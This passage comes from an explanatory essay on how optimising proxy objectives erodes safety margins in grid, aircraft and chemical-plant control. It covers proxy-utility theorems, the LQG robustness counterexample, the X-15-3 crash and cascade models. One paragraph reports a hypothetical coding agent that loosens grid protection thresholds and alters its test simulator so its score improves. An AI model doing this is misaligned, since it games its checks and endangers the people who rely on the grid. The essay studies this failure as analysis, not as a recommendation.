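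An invented example shows why utility rises before it falls. Let revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6.9 frees enough of the budget to raise revenue from 1 to about 1.55, so the total rises. It peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. Further trades still raise the proxy, but they get steadily worse. Once diversity is down to 1 and revenue is up to 7, giving up another 0.1 of diversity adds only about 0.014 to revenue. If the attributes cannot go below zero, the system finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the others at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the system's early results would have looked good.

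### How bad the end state can get

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimisation is certain to do harm, with no limit on how much. The main condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns can produce this condition. With some technical assumptions, it holds if the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

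They prove that compactness holds if and only if the following is true for every utility level u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute that the proxy omits: if the attribute's lowest possible value is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility to u or below. They also prove that, under strong assumptions, updating the proxy or limiting the robot's impact can prevent this loss.

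The condition on the lowest value matters for a grid. If the dispatch software enforces a line's rating, the margin stops at zero, and the theorem does not guarantee that stopping there is harmful. The philosopher Sven Neth makes this objection in *Against Proxy Optimization* with a simple case. Two goods, x and y, each at least zero, must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The optimiser always ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of about 4.25. Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. Utility falls from 6 if the optimiser starts at x = y = 3, but rises from 4 if it starts at x = y = 2, although the best possible state has a utility of about 6.6.

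Neth's second objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. This excludes, for instance, a public for whom nothing could be worse than a total blackout, but surely a controller could harm that public too.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its minimum and every feasible state that puts it at the minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are today, though the proof does not show how soon. For a town that now keeps 20 MW of margin, the controller can save at most €600 an hour by filling the line, so Actual Balance holds if the margin is worth more than €600 an hour to the public. This is a better test for grid engineers than compactness because they can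 at least try to answer it, though they would still need a way to value the margin.

### Where the premises fail

Keeping some margins free leaves the metric unchanged or even improves it. For example, line losses rise with the square of the current, so a metric that counts losses improves when lines are lightly loaded. *Locational Marginal Pricing (LMP)*, an online tutorial, uses the example of a plant that must generate 105 MW to deliver 100. If the town's line loses 5 MW when full, the last megawatt delivered adds 0.1 MW of losses, which costs €2. The net cost of keeping that megawatt of margin falls from €30 to €28, and the controller still fills the line. But if local power cost only €21, a euro more than remote power, the controller would stop at 50 MW and leave half the line free. Like the protection from Swissgrid's expensive fast reserve, this margin lasts only while prices favour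 it.

Wang and Huang (2026) study this kind of overlap more generally in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that agents move effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which its evaluators score. Effort spent on a scored quality can also benefit an unscored one, just as cutting losses benefits the line's margin. They argue that this overlap reduces the neglect of the unscored quality but eliminates it only if the two qualities move together perfectly.

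Their model also covers optima that lie inside the limits. If the first bit of effort on each quality is extremely productive, the system puts some effort into every quality, but too little into the unscored ones. For example, suppose two qualities are equally important, only one is scored, and returns grow as the square root of effort. If the system gives 80% weight to the score and 20% to the designers' real aims, the unscored quality gets less than 4% of the effort, when it should get half.

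In the town example, the version of J that kept 5.5 MW free made the controller stop short of the limit because the estimated risk rose steeply enough. If the true risk were twice the estimate, the right margin would be about 12.5 MW, so more than half of the margin that the public should want would be missing. No alarm would sound, and a check that looks only for lines at their limits would miss this erosion.

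Designers might instead give the controller a target to reach rather than a quantity to maximise. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, starts by doubting that Russell's remark applies to such a system. A factory AI that only has to make 15 widgets has little reason to push anything to an extreme. The post then finds a problem with this. If the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, its expected value is

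−variance(v) − (mean(v) − 15)²

Once the mean is 15, the AI can improve its score only by reducing the variance, and it may go to extremes to do that. In the post's example it builds excess capacity, which on a grid might mean more reserve and a larger margin. But a controller told to hold the frequency at exactly 50 hertz could also turn up the gain of its battery loops, which uses up their stability margins. If the target were any frequency within a stated band, there would be less incentive to reduce the variance further once the frequency stayed reliably inside the band.

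The third premise, that the controller can make the exchange, fails if the controller has few options or little computing power. A tool that cannot redispatch plants cannot fill the town's line, however much that would improve its score. A weak optimiser may also stop early, with luck while the trades are still good, as they were at first in the content example. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They penalise an agent for departing from a default policy that was chosen without knowledge of the agent's environment or of what the designers want. Under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength beats the default, however little information about the true objective the designers can convey. The proof shows only that a good strength exists, so an engineer would still have to find it.

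A weak optimiser can also have a large effect if it acts repeatedly. A controller that trims the town's margin by only 0.1 MW every five minutes will use up all 20 MW in under 17 hours, unless something else restores the margin in the meantime.

A very capable controller might move the limits rather than stop at them. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages in their scenario are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which lowers the outage count, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The claim that margins shrink only to the nearest enforced limit assumes that the controller cannot change that limit, but an agent with write access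 to the protection settings can.

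## Three cases from control engineering

Control engineers have faced this trade-off before. By the early 1970s they could compute feedback laws that were provably optimal for a stated objective. They then found that some of these laws had almost no stability margin.

### The LQG regulator

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator minimises an average cost. It assumes a linear plant, with normally distributed noise disturbing both the plant and its sensors. The plant's state x is the list of numbers needed to predict its behaviour, such as position and speed, and u is the control input. The cost is the long-run expected value of

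xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where the matrix Q penalises distance from the target and R penalises control effort. Like J, it reduces everything to one number.

If sensors measure the whole state exactly, the optimal controller multiplies each state variable by a fixed gain. This controller, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), has good margins under standard conditions, whatever the plant and the weights. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR*, a set of online course notes, derives these margins from a bound on L, the complex number that describes how one trip around the loop changes the size and phase of an oscillation. The oscillation sustains itself if L = −1. For the LQR, |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so L is always at least a distance of 1 from −1.

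Multiplying the loop's gain by k can start a sustained oscillation only if L equals −1/k at some frequency. For any k above one half, −1/k lies between −2 and 0, inside the circle that L cannot enter. The gain can therefore fall by up to half (6 decibels) or rise without limit before a sustained oscillation starts. Extra lag rotates L around zero without changing its size, so it can bring L to −1 only where L is at distance 1 from zero. There, L is also at least 1 from −1, so the points L, 0 and −1 form an equilateral triangle or one with a wider angle at 0. L must therefore rotate by at least 60 degrees to reach −1, which gives a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees.

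Real sensors are noisy and usually measure only part of the state. The LQG regulator therefore estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which corrects a model's prediction with each new measurement, and then applies the LQR gains as if the estimate were exact. This combination minimises the expected cost, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions (2021)*, a machine learning textbook, warns that it leads to "misplaced optimism about robustness".

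### A counterexample with two states

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled whether any margin is guaranteed once the controller has to estimate the state. The whole abstract reads "There are none." The proof is a plant with two states:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + mu + w

measurement y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, v is sensor noise of intensity 1, and m is the strength of the actuator, which the designer believes is exactly 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on performance relative to effort.

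The optimal controller sets u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark estimates. Its filter copies the plant's equations with m = 1 and w = 0, and adds d(y − x̂₁) to each as a correction. The two gains are

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The plant and the filter together have four variables. The loop is stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive, and two of the coefficients depend on m. They give the conditions

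d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

Finding when the loop could come to rest away from its target gives the second condition without the polynomial. With the noise and all four rates of change at zero, the filter's first equation gives x̂₁ + x̂₂ = −de, where e is the estimation error x₁ − x̂₁. Therefore u = dfe. The filter's second equation then gives x̂₂ = −dfe − de, so x̂₁ = dfe and x₁ = (1 + df)e. The plant is at rest only if mu = x₁, which requires mdf = 1 + df. At that value of m the loop no longer returns to its target, and with a stronger actuator it diverges.

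If q and σ are both 60, the square roots are both 8, so f = d = 10 and df = 100. The first condition becomes m > 0.92, and the second becomes m < 1.01. A full stability test of the polynomial raises the lower limit to about 0.93. The loop therefore becomes unstable if the actuator is slightly more than 1% stronger than the designer believed, or about 7% weaker. If the controller could measure both states and used the same f, the loop would be stable for any m above 0.2.

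The margin shrinks further as q and σ grow. With both gains at 100, the loop would become unstable if the actuator were more than 0.01% too strong. Doyle pointed out that designers had often treated a lower weight on control effort, or a higher assumed disturbance, as a way to improve a loop.

The cost function does not account for error in the model. It averages over every possible course of w and v, but always with m equal to 1, so a controller that would still work with m at 1.02 gets no better score for it. The grid controller's J has the same omission if its estimate of cascade probability averages over storms and plant failures but treats every line rating as exact.

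A learning algorithm that optimises the same cost function has the same problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took a version of this plant with weights of 1,000 and searched for a good controller by trial and improvement, starting from 30,000 random points. The best controller they found had a cost about 8% above the optimum. It stayed stable only if the gain was between 0.963 and 1.011 times its nominal value, and its phase margin was a third of a degree. The exact optimum was even more fragile, with an upper gain limit of 1.0007 times nominal.

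### Is the counterexample typical?

Model predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem at every step, is common in industry and often relies on a similar estimator. If vanishing margins were typical, engineers would presumably see them often. They may avoid them by choosing reasonable weights, and the two-state plant is unusual in that one disturbance affects both states equally. For that plant, however, no choice of weights gives a large margin. Even as q and σ approach zero, df falls only to 16, so the actuator can be at most 6.25% too strong.

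Suppose instead that the disturbance enters only at the actuator, which is more usual. With q and σ both at 1, the upper limit on m is still only about 1.08. But if the designer keeps q at 1 and designs the filter as if σ were a million, the loop tolerates any gain between about 0.52 and 6.05 times nominal, and its phase margin is about 51 degrees. This method, called loop transfer recovery, makes the filter follow the measurements more closely, and the margins approach those of the LQR. But the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise, so the expected cost goes up.

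Stable plants are also at risk. Doyle wrote that it is easy to construct stable plants with arbitrarily small margins, though his two-page note doesn't include an example. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount a design study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing, and its report recommended common sense in modifying designs based on pure theory. Starting in 1975, these failures helped shift the field's attention from optimality to robustness.

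### Putting the margin into the objective

Robust control, the field that grew out of this shift, includes model error in the design problem. One of its basic quantities is the sensitivity,

S = 1 / (1 + L)

which is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at a given frequency. The loop suppresses disturbances where |S| is below 1 and amplifies them where it is above 1. Because |1 + L| is the distance from L to the danger point −1, the peak of |S| is the inverse of the smallest such distance. A designer who requires a peak of no more than 2 therefore keeps L at least one half away from −1. This guarantees that the gain can double and that the phase margin is at least 29 degrees.

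In the two-state example with q and σ at 60, |S| is 101 for a constant disturbance, so limiting the peak of |S| to any value below 101 would have ruled out that controller. H-infinity control, one of the main robust methods, minimises a worst case over all frequencies instead of an average. The structured singular value, another tool from the same period, measures how much error a system can tolerate when several components are wrong at once.

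This second tool matters for networks because checking the margin of each loop separately can miss instability. Safonov and Fan record a 1979 counterexample showing that every loop can have a comfortable margin while the others stay at their nominal gains, yet small simultaneous changes can make the whole system unstable. A grid controller that preserved a margin on every battery separately would still need a joint check.

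To make trained controllers more robust, Venkataraman and Seiler add random perturbations at the plant's input during training, so that a fragile controller scores badly. The size of the perturbations determines how much performance the designer gives up for robustness.

Robust methods protect only against the kinds and sizes of error that the designer specifies, and on some plants no controller is robust. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that fragility can also increase the amount of data needed to learn a controller. The paper proves a lower bound on the extra control cost of any method that turns a fixed set of recorded data into a stabilising linear controller. The bound is high when small errors in the model raise the control cost sharply and the data contain little information about the parameters that matter. Variants of the two-state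 plant can have both properties, so a learned controller may need a great deal of data on the plants where mistakes are most dangerous.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

Feedback cannot suppress disturbances at every frequency. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, showed in the 1940s that for a stable loop whose gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. This form applies to plants that are stable without control. For an unstable plant the integral is positive, and amplification has to outweigh suppression.

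Suppose a designer wants to cut disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second. This reduction has an area of ln 10, or about 2.3, which must reappear as amplification elsewhere. If the loop can spread that area evenly over a band 10 radians per second wide, disturbances in that band grow by only 26%. If delays and slow actuators confine it to a band 2 radians per second wide, disturbances there grow more than threefold, and L comes within about 0.32 of −1. Slower hardware therefore leaves a smaller stability margin for the same low-frequency performance.

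The battery controller with a half-second delay shows the same trade-off. Doubling its gain k from 1 to 2 per second halves the error from slow disturbances but raises the peak of |S| from about 1.6 to about 3.1, for oscillations with a period of a little over two seconds. If last year's disturbances were nearly all slow, tuning the controller to minimize last year's mean squared error would favor the higher gain. The score would get worse only if faster disturbances appeared, perhaps because someone connected new equipment nearby.

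Bode's integral rules out improvement at every frequency at once, but moving amplification to frequencies where disturbances never occur is still good engineering. It is dangerous, though, to assume that disturbances won't occur at a frequency because none have so far.

### The adaptive controller of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that flew from the lower atmosphere to the edge of space. The force from its control surfaces depended on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, which ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A gain that suited thin air would be far too high in dense air. In two of the three aircraft built, the pilot could select the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive controller that set its own gains and was designed to operate near instability.

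NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that adjusted its own gain. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and a simple model computed the desired response. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and measured responses by the gain, and used the result to move the control surfaces. Because a higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, the controller raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. It was therefore designed to have almost no gain margin in normal operation.

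For most of the programme this worked well. The system flew 65 times and needed no accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. Pilots generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed. NASA judged it superior to the fixed-gain systems for flights out of the atmosphere, where it damped oscillations earlier during re-entry. In other phases of flight, pilots rated the two kinds of system about equally, so the high gain gave them little noticeable benefit there.

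The small oscillation served as a proxy for the distance to instability, but the proxy sometimes failed. Slack in the mechanical linkages absorbed small movements, so the gain could stay at its maximum during re-entry even after the thickening air had made that setting unstable. The surfaces also could not move faster than 26 degrees per second. A large command could push them to this limit and mask the oscillation, so that the gain changer raised the gain when it should have cut it. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and on two flights a saturated pitch loop left the pilot briefly unable to control roll.

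The X-15-3 broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a set of NASA slides by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the aircraft slowly yawed to the right. Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered it in thin air. His inputs suggest that he misread an attitude display that had two modes. The aircraft then entered a spin.

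The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that structural loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they list the controller as a contributing factor, not as the cause that began the accident. They blame managers for not requiring tests of the experiment's hardware in flight conditions, and they fault both the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams to the malfunctions. They think the flight could very probably have recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. They also think Adams could probably have prevented the limit cycle by disengaging the MH-96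 when he took manual control, as the procedure required. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also points to failures in the electrical power and instruments, and to oversights in the design of the pilot's interface.

According to NASA (2015), the limit cycle prevented the aircraft from recovering in pitch, although engineers had considered such oscillations benign when they looked at the control system alone. The limit cycle became fatal in combination with other failures. The MH-96 had used up a margin that the aircraft rarely needed unless several things went wrong together.

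A different adaptive controller might have coped. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with one control surface 80% less effective. Their model of the MH-96 lost control in much the same way as the real one, while a modern design with a stability proof recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that the modern design would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely. Their simulation is too limited to support that claim, because it represents the electrical fault as a weakened control surface and doesn't reproduce the recovery from the spin.

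The X-15-3 is weak evidence that optimisation erodes margins unnoticed, because its engineers chose the high gain openly and knew about the limit cycles. It is better evidence of what happens when an unrelated fault occurs in a system with a thin margin. NASA later took a more cautious approach with its Space Launch System rocket. The rocket's adaptive element adjusts a conventional fixed-gain controller, raising the gain when tracking errors are excessive and lowering it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA describes the design as directly tied to classical stability margins.

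### Back-off in process control

Chemical plants usually earn most when they run at a limit, such as a reactor's highest permitted temperature or a pump's full capacity. The simplest approach is then to hold the plant at that limit, possibly with a safety margin called back-off (Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, 2020). Disturbances make some back-off necessary, because a reactor whose average temperature was exactly at its limit would exceed it about half the time.

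Suppose the limit is 200 °C and each extra degree earns €40 an hour, so the shadow price of the limit is €40 an hour per degree. The temperature is normally distributed around its set point, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The operators accept being over the limit 0.13% of the time, so they choose a set point of 194 °C, three standard deviations below the limit.

A better controller now halves the standard deviation to 1 °C, so the operators can move the set point to 197 °C and still exceed the limit only 0.13% of the time. The three extra degrees earn €120 an hour, or €960,000 over a year of 8,000 hours, with no increase in risk by the plant's own measure.

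But the distance to the limit has halved, and the risk is the same only for the variation that the controller reduced. Suppose the temperature sensor starts to read 3 °C too low. The controller holds the reading at the set point, so the reactor runs 3 °C hotter than intended. With the old controller, the true average would be 197 °C and the reactor would be over its limit about 7% of the time. With the new one, the average would be 200 °C and the reactor would be over its limit half the time.

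The controller may also stop working as designed. If a cooling valve sticks and the standard deviation returns to 2 °C while the set point stays at 197 °C, the reactor exceeds its limit about 7% of the time, roughly 50 times as often as the operators accepted.

Research on back-off tends to treat it as a loss to minimise. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* proposes choosing the control structure that makes this loss smallest, although its estimates allow for some model uncertainty. Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024) design the controller and the set point together so that the variables at their limits vary as little as possible and the others stay within bounds. Holding some variables steady shifts the disturbance to others. In the reactor, the flow of cooling water might swing more widely to keep the temperature steady. This is harmless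 if the cooling system has spare capacity, but it uses up part of that system's margin.

*Smart Plant Approach to Increased Plant Profitability*, a conference abstract, notes that concern over plant economics has created an incentive to operate closer to physical and safety limits. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the limit. Crossing a purity specification may mean reprocessing a batch, so operators can learn from experience how far to stay from it. They can't learn that way how far to stay below the temperature at which the reactor may explode, and a normal distribution fitted to ordinary days predicts the worst hour in ten years poorly.

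For a dangerous limit, the set point should include an allowance that doesn't shrink when control improves:

set point = limit − 3 × standard deviation − allowance

With an allowance of 3 °C for sensor error and similar faults, the better controller would run at 194 °C. The faulty sensor would then put the reactor over its limit only 0.13% of the time. The better controller would still be worth €120 an hour more than the old one, which would have to run at 191 °C under the same rule. But the allowance also costs €120 an hour, so someone has to enforce it.

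The set point should also move back from the limit automatically when a valve reaches the end of its range or the advanced controller switches off. If that fails, a separate shutdown system with its own sensor can protect the reactor. Some engineers also vary the back-off, using less when disturbances are small. This recovers more of the lost profit, but it makes the margin thinnest in calm periods, when a sensor can drift just as easily.

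## Fewer cascades but larger ones

When better control steadied the reactor's temperature, its operators moved the set point closer to the limit. Something similar can happen on a grid when a controller makes cascades rarer. Load on the network grows, or its owners put off strengthening it, until the cascades that still happen are larger than before. A controller scored on cascade probability could meet its target throughout.

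The evidence for fewer but larger cascades comes from blackout records, abstract models and simulated grids. None of the models contains a trained controller. Each uses a fixed rule to prevent some failures, and the studies examine what happens to the rest.

### How common large blackouts are

If blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 MW, one blackout in 22,000 would exceed 1,000 MW, and one in about 500 million would exceed 2,000 MW.

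Real blackouts of that size are far more common. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) collects records from several countries in which the frequency of blackouts falls roughly as a power of their size. The exponents run from −1.3 to −2.0 in North America, depending on how size is measured. They are about −1.6 in Sweden and New Zealand, −1.7 in Norway, and −1.8 or −1.9 in China. With an exponent of −2 and a smallest size of 100 MW, one blackout in 10 exceeds 1,000 MW and one in 20 exceeds 2,000 MW.

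With a tail this heavy, large blackouts cause much of the total harm. If the exponent is −2, each tenfold band of sizes, such as 100 to 1,000 MW, contains a tenth as many blackouts as the band below it, but they are ten times as large, so every band adds the same expected loss. If the exponent is −1.5, each band contains about a third as many blackouts as the one below and adds about three times as much expected loss. The pattern must end at some size, because no blackout can be larger than the grid.

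Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2004) point out that risk methods that treat failures as independent produce exponential tails, which make the risk of large blackouts look negligible. They also admit that their North American record covers only 15 years, which limits how precisely anyone can describe its tail.

### The branching model

Failures in a cascade are not independent, and a branching process is the simplest model of that. Each failed component causes a random number of further failures, with mean λ. One initial failure leads on average to λ failures in the next stage, λ² in the stage after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total is

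1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the chance of r failures in total falls roughly as r^−1.5 up to a size of about

r₀ = 1 / (λ − 1 − ln λ)

and exponentially beyond it.

| λ | Mean number of failures | Size beyond which cascades become exponentially rare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 190 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 20,000 |

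At λ = 1, the critical point, r₀ is infinite and the power law extends across the whole network. Its exponent of −1.5 is within the range found in blackout records. If λ is above 1, a cascade may still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until no components are left to fail.

An abstract model called CASCADE relates λ to margins. It has 1,000 identical components, each with a limit of 1, and their loads spread evenly between some minimum and that limit. Each failure adds 0.0004 to the load on every other component, so it topples those that were within 0.0004 of their limit. If the average load is L, the loads cover a range 2(1 − L) wide, and the number of components that close to the limit is on average

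λ = 1,000 × 0.0004 / (2(1 − L)) = 0.2 / (1 − L)

In this model, λ is inversely proportional to the average margin, 1 − L. At an average load of 60%, λ is 0.5 and large cascades are very rare. At 80%, λ is 1 and the power law appears. At 90%, λ is 2, and Dobson and colleagues calculate an 80% chance that a small disturbance brings down all 1,000 components.

A controller can therefore reduce the number of cascades while making them larger on average. Suppose a grid has a 2% chance each day of an initial failure, and λ is 0.5. A failure has a 1 − e^−λ, or 39%, chance of causing at least one more, so the daily cascade probability is 0.79%. The controller then halves the rate of initial failures to 1% but runs the lines closer to their limits, which raises λ to 0.9. Each failure now has a 59% chance of spreading. The daily cascade probability drops to 0.59%, and the controller's score J improves.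 But the expected number of failures per day rises from 0.04 to 0.1, because the average initial failure now ends with ten components out instead of two.

### A sandpile with a controller

The rise in λ in that example was an assumption. In the model from *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza, 2013), the control itself causes the rise.

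Noël and colleagues started from the sandpile of Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, the standard example of self-organised criticality, in which a system drifts to its critical point without anyone tuning it. In the version they used, each node of a large random network has three neighbours and can hold two grains of sand, which represent load. A third grain makes the node topple and send one grain to each neighbour. Any neighbour that now has three grains topples too. Each grain that moves has a small probability ε of disappearing on the way. When the toppling stops, a new grain arrives and the next step begins. The size s of a cascade is the number of topplings, which is zero if the new grain causes none.

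Without control, each new grain lands on a random node. The controller can influence only where the grain lands, by setting μ, the probability that it lands on a full node and so starts a cascade. It cannot change ε, the network or the toppling rule. A low μ means avoiding cascades wherever possible, and a high μ means setting them off on purpose while they are small.

In the long run, as much sand has to leave the network as enters it. One grain enters at each step. Each toppling moves three grains and loses 3ε of them on average, so

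3ε⟨s⟩ = 1

where ⟨s⟩ is the mean size over all steps, including those with no cascade. If ε is 0.05, ⟨s⟩ is 6.7. The equation does not contain μ, so the controller cannot alter this mean. It can only decide how many cascades share the work. The average size of a cascade that does start is 1/(3εμ), which is 6.7 topplings at μ = 0.99 and 133 at μ = 0.05.

At μ = 0.05, about 20 grains arrive for every cascade, and each toppling removes only 0.15 of a grain. Short cascades can't remove the sand fast enough, so it builds up until enough nodes are full to sustain long cascades, and the network approaches its critical point.

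The branching model makes this precise. A toppling node sends sand to two neighbours that have not yet toppled. (The third is the one that set it off.) Each grain arrives with probability 1 − ε and causes a toppling if the neighbour is full. If φ is the chance that a full node's neighbour is also full, then λ = 2(1 − ε)φ. The first node to topple has three such neighbours, so the average cascade has (1 + λ/2)/(1 − λ) topplings. Setting this equal to 1/(3εμ) gives

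λ = 2(1 − 3εμ) / (2 + 3εμ)

As μ approaches zero, λ approaches 1 for any value of ε. For this kind of branching, cascades become exponentially rare beyond a size of roughly 1/(1 − λ)². The table compares the two settings for ε = 0.05.

| | μ = 0.99 | μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a cascade | 99% | 5% |
| Mean size over all steps | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Mean size of a cascade that starts | 6.7 | 133 |
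| λ | 0.79 | 0.989 |
| Chance that a full node's neighbour is full (φ) | 42% | 52% |
| Size beyond which cascades become exponentially rare | about 23 | about 8,000 |

The change in φ should worry an engineer. The local measure of crowding rises by only ten percentage points, which might look tolerable on a dashboard, but the largest plausible cascade grows more than 300-fold. Noël and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of networks with a million nodes, with fewer large cascades than in the uncontrolled system at μ = 0.99 and a heavier tail at μ = 0.05.

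### The best setting depends on the cost of large cascades

A controller scored on the frequency of cascades would set μ as close to zero as it could. Adding a penalty for every toppling would not help, because the mean number of topplings per step, and therefore the mean penalty, is the same at every μ. Any reward for quiet steps would still favour the lowest μ.

The best choice of μ changes if a cascade's cost rises faster than its size. Noël and colleagues give the controller a benefit of 1 for each step without a cascade and try two steepening cost functions. In the first, each of the first 1,000 topplings in a cascade costs 0.03 and each one after that costs 0.5. The expected cost is lowest at μ of about 0.375. In the second, a cascade of size s costs 0.01 × s^1.3, and the best μ is about 0.24. A higher exponent makes large cascades more costly and raises the best μ.

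This is a fair objection to any blanket claim that preventing small failures is a mistake. At μ = 0.24, three steps in four pass without a cascade, and preventing small failures is the right policy for those costs. The problem is that the score omits the costs of large cascades, which also made cascade probability a poor substitute for expected loss. The omission does more damage in the sandpile because the controller creates the large cascades by successfully preventing small ones.

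Even with the right cost function, a controller that only chooses where sand lands cannot make large cascades arbitrarily rare, because μ cannot exceed 1. If very little sand disappears in transit and large cascades have a very high cost, the expected cost is high even at the best μ.

### A controller that can remove load

The sandpile result depends on the strong restriction that sand can leave only through cascades. *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (De Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that may also remove one grain from any site before each new grain arrives, at a penalty β. The controller's score is the average number of topplings per step plus the penalties for removals.

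They solve the problem exactly for several kinds of network, including a single row of sites that loses sand at both ends. One example is a row of nine sites, each able to hold one grain. If the controller never intervenes, the row averages 9.2 topplings per step. If each removal counts as four topplings, the best policy is to clear the middle five sites whenever they hold sand. Topplings then fall to 0.44 per step, and the combined total, including removals, is about 3.6. The best policy protects a wider strip when removals count for less, and does nothing when each removal counts as more than 12.5 topplings.

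The controller protects the middle first because a grain there has the furthest to travel before it leaves, and so causes the most toppling on its way. Total load would be a poor guide to where the controller should add protection.

Here control greatly reduces the total amount of toppling, which Noël's controller could not reduce. Cascades therefore become fewer but larger when a controller avoids them without relieving the load behind them. A grid controller can also relieve load, but redispatch and paid cuts in demand cost money, and J includes that cost as a penalty. De Jongh and colleagues also count every toppling equally. They suggest that a nonlinear penalty for large avalanches might lead to policies that put more weight on preventing catastrophes.

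In *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models* (2013), Cajueiro and Andrade trigger avalanches at nearly full sites and find that very large events become less likely, which agrees with Noël's result at high μ. The size of such effects depends on the toppling rule. *Controlling Cost in Sandpile Models Through Local Adjustment of Drive* (2019) compares the Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld sandpile with the Manna model, a variant with random toppling, and reports that the Manna model responds less to changes in where the sand lands.

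A single intervention also involves a trade-off between frequency and size. De Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026), in *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model*, study which site a controller should empty in a square block of full sites. The best choice balances shrinking the largest avalanches against shrinking as many avalanches as possible.

### Preventing small outages in the OPA model

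Customers on a real grid use power as it arrives, so load does not accumulate until a blackout releases it. Instead, demand rises relative to the capacity of the lines, and engineers relieve that stress by strengthening the network, sometimes in response to a blackout.

The OPA model, named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, PSERC and the University of Alaska, includes this slow process. On each simulated day, some lines fail at random. The model then redispatches the power stations with a linear programme much like the one for the town, cutting off customers only where necessary. Overloaded lines fail with a fixed probability, and the model redispatches until no more lines fail. Between days, demand grows at about 2% a year. If the day ended in a blackout, the lines involved get slightly higher limits. The model also adds generation when spare capacity runs low.

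Growth in demand erodes a grid's margins, and upgrades after blackouts restore them. A grid with thinner margins has more blackouts and so gets more upgrades. In an example from Dobson and colleagues, the average line loading settles at about 70% of the limits. When the upgrades to lines and generators are well coordinated, blackout sizes follow a power law, even though nobody has set the model to its critical point.

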